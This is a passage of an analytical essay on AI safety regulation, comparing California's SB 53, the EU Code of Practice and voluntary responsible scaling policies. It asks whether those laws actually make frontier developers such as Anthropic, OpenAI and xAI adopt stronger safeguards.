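The state laws also seem to miss many of the companies that broke their promises. In Hubinger's account, most of the industry commits to a standard and the government then deals with the rest. By December 2025 the rest included the six Seoul signatories without a published framework for frontier models: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung. IBM and Samsung have more than enough revenue to count as large frontier developers under SB 53, but neither is known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Inflection, Mistral and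 Zhipu probably had less than $500 million in revenue in 2025. From the outside, California's law seems to apply mainly to companies that had already kept their promises. The EU's lower compute threshold and lack of a revenue test make its law better suited to dealing with the rest.

Hubinger has become much more pessimistic. In a comment on Karnofsky's explanation of the new RSP, he wrote that the theory behind such policies depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which was now "extremely unlikely to happen". Anthropic had therefore moved to a theory based on transparency. According to thezvi's post, Hubinger also said people should now give the original theory less weight.

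SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Hubinger wrote this, and the EU Code had existed for seven months. The regulation he had in mind would make a developer stop until its safeguards were ready, so he presumably didn't count disclosure laws. Karnofsky makes a similar distinction. He thinks that requiring developers to have an RSP-like policy is a large part of the most promising regulation, but that nobody has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

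That describes the American laws fairly but leaves out the Code, which forbids a signatory to proceed with a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable. The company sets its own criteria for that judgment, but the rule still requires more than disclosure. Hubinger's forecast also now looks too gloomy. Since February, Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for binding national rules, and a bill with emergency powers to stop a model has reached Congress, though none of this has become law.

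The most important safeguards may spread without a statute. Anthropic's review says that other companies have adopted classifiers against biological weapons similar to its own, and cites OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such classifiers. If OpenAI copied Anthropic's, an expensive safeguard spread through the race to the top without any legal requirement. But the only evidence of copying is Anthropic's account and the order of events. OpenAI might have built classifiers anyway, because its framework had said since 2023 that it would not deploy a model that still posed a high risk after safeguards.

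Karnofsky now thinks the race to the top mostly works this way. He used to imagine companies competing over the text of their policies. He now expects companies to adopt policies, those with committed staff to do something useful under them, and the others to then try to match whatever the public can see. If he is right, a law that requires a document doesn't produce the safeguards, but it may help by showing which companies have them.

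There is some evidence that publication alone can make a developer more careful. After Anthropic published a report on its biological and chemical safeguards in 2025, Karnofsky saw staff object to proposed exemptions because the company would have to explain them in the next edition. The company could still grant an exemption, but someone had to defend it first. SB 53's transparency reports could create similar, though weaker, pressure at other companies, because a summary of test results gives outsiders much less to compare between models than a detailed report on particular safeguards.

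The opposing worry is that mild policies make people complacent. When ARC Evals (later METR) introduced the idea of RSPs, it expected companies with "field-tested" policies to become a valuable resource for broader rules. A critic in the discussion thread *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* objected that this kind of language seemed designed to give a false sense of security about more powerful systems. The same objection applies to a law that requires companies to publish such policies, because legislators who voted for it may feel that they have dealt with the problem.

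### A developer that does only what SB 53 requires

One way to measure the law's effect is to compare a hypothetical developer that does exactly what SB 53 requires with what companies did in 2024. The difference depends heavily on the company.

Before 2024, Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, with capability thresholds and safeguards tied to them. It also had a responsible officer and a process for staff to report breaches anonymously, and it had promised to publish key materials about its tests and deployment decisions. If SB 53's heavier duties had applied then (Anthropic earned too little at the time), it would have had to add some subjects to its framework, such as the risks of using a model internally, and send the state summaries of those risks every three months. It would also have had to report any critical safety incident within 15 days, give monthly updates to staff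 who raised concerns, and keep unredacted copies of its published documents.

None of this would have delayed a release or changed which dangerous abilities Anthropic tested for. The main new burden would have been legal risk, because missing a deadline in its own framework could have led to a fine.

Anthropic could also have complied with SB 53 while doing much less than it did. It could have removed the pause, the fixed testing intervals and the requirement that experts try and fail to get catastrophic help from an ASL-3 model. It could have cut its model cards down to short summaries. The law requires more reporting to the state than a leader did in 2024, but less of almost everything that makes a model safer.

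By contrast, almost every SB 53 requirement would have been a new public obligation for xAI in 2024. The company had promised at Seoul to write a framework but had not published one by the end of that year. To comply, it would have had to decide which abilities it considered catastrophic, test for them, say what safeguards it would apply, and review the results before releasing a model. It would also have had to describe its security, name the people and procedures responsible, publish a report on each new frontier model, and give safety staff an anonymous reporting channel.

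But xAI would decide how much safer its models became. For example, its framework might set a single threshold for biological weapons, the ability to guide a complete beginner through every step of making one. The company might test for this with a short questionnaire and promise a refusal filter for any model that reached the threshold. It would then have to give every new model the questionnaire and add the filter if the model reached the threshold. This would offer some protection, but it would catch only a model so dangerous that almost any test would reveal it, and SB 53 contains no standard under which the state could object that the threshold was too high.

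Karnofsky concedes much the same about RSPs. He says they get most of their effect from people inside the company who take them seriously, and that nobody knows enough about managing these risks to write a policy that would work at a company where nobody cares. SB 53 can require a developer to employ someone to write the framework. That person may become an advocate for safety, but the law can't ensure it.

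Using 2024 as the baseline also overstates the law's effect. xAI published a framework in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so not everything that changed in between can be attributed to the law. Compared with 2025, the law mainly added reports, penalties and a duty for xAI to follow its framework. The law's effect depends on what xAI would have done in 2026 without it, which nobody can observe. If the pressure from Seoul would have lasted, the law added little. If xAI would have followed Anthropic in loosening its policy, as Williams and Freund feared other companies would, the law kept a framework in place but couldn't preserve any particular promise in it.

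### What evidence would settle the question

The clearest evidence that law matters would be a rival that published its first framework only when a law applied to it. Mistral and IBM are the best candidates in Europe, because both missed the Seoul deadline and later signed the Code. If either has a model with systemic risk and sends the AI Office a framework now that the Commission can enforce the Act, after years of ignoring a voluntary promise, it will be hard to explain the change by anything other than the law. The public might not find out, because the Code requires so little publication.

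California's revenue threshold allows a similar test, because several developers that are now exempt from publishing a framework will probably pass $500 million in the next few years. If a company published nothing until the January after it passed the threshold, that would show that the law had made the difference. If most companies published a framework well before then, customers and investors would seem to be enough. Magic, a startup on METR's list that did not sign at Seoul, is a single early example of a company publishing before the law required it.

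The frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI have written for SB 53 are weaker evidence. Anthropic clearly wrote its framework because of the law, which it cites as the reason. But both companies already had voluntary frameworks, and writing a second one doesn't show that either company now handles its models differently. Comparing each company's tests before and after January 2026 would provide stronger evidence, especially if staff testified that they had run a test because the SB 53 framework required it. Such testimony could come from California's suit against OpenAI or, from 2028, the audits in Illinois.

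It would be even more telling if a law made a company restore a safeguard it had dropped, but there is no known case of this. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI responded by defending its reading of the framework rather than adding the safeguards that the Midas Project said were missing. A court order or settlement that made OpenAI follow its own internal policies would come close, although the state sued under older laws, not SB 53.

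If Congress displaced the state laws without replacing their duties, Meta's behavior would test the voluntary routes, since it has not signed the EU Code. If Meta kept publishing a framework and reporting on its models when no American law required it, those routes would deserve more credit than they can get now. The White House accord offers an earlier test, because its signatories promised outside audits more than a year before any state requires them. Meta and xAI have no history of such audits, so announcing an auditor in that time would be evidence that the accord had changed their practices.
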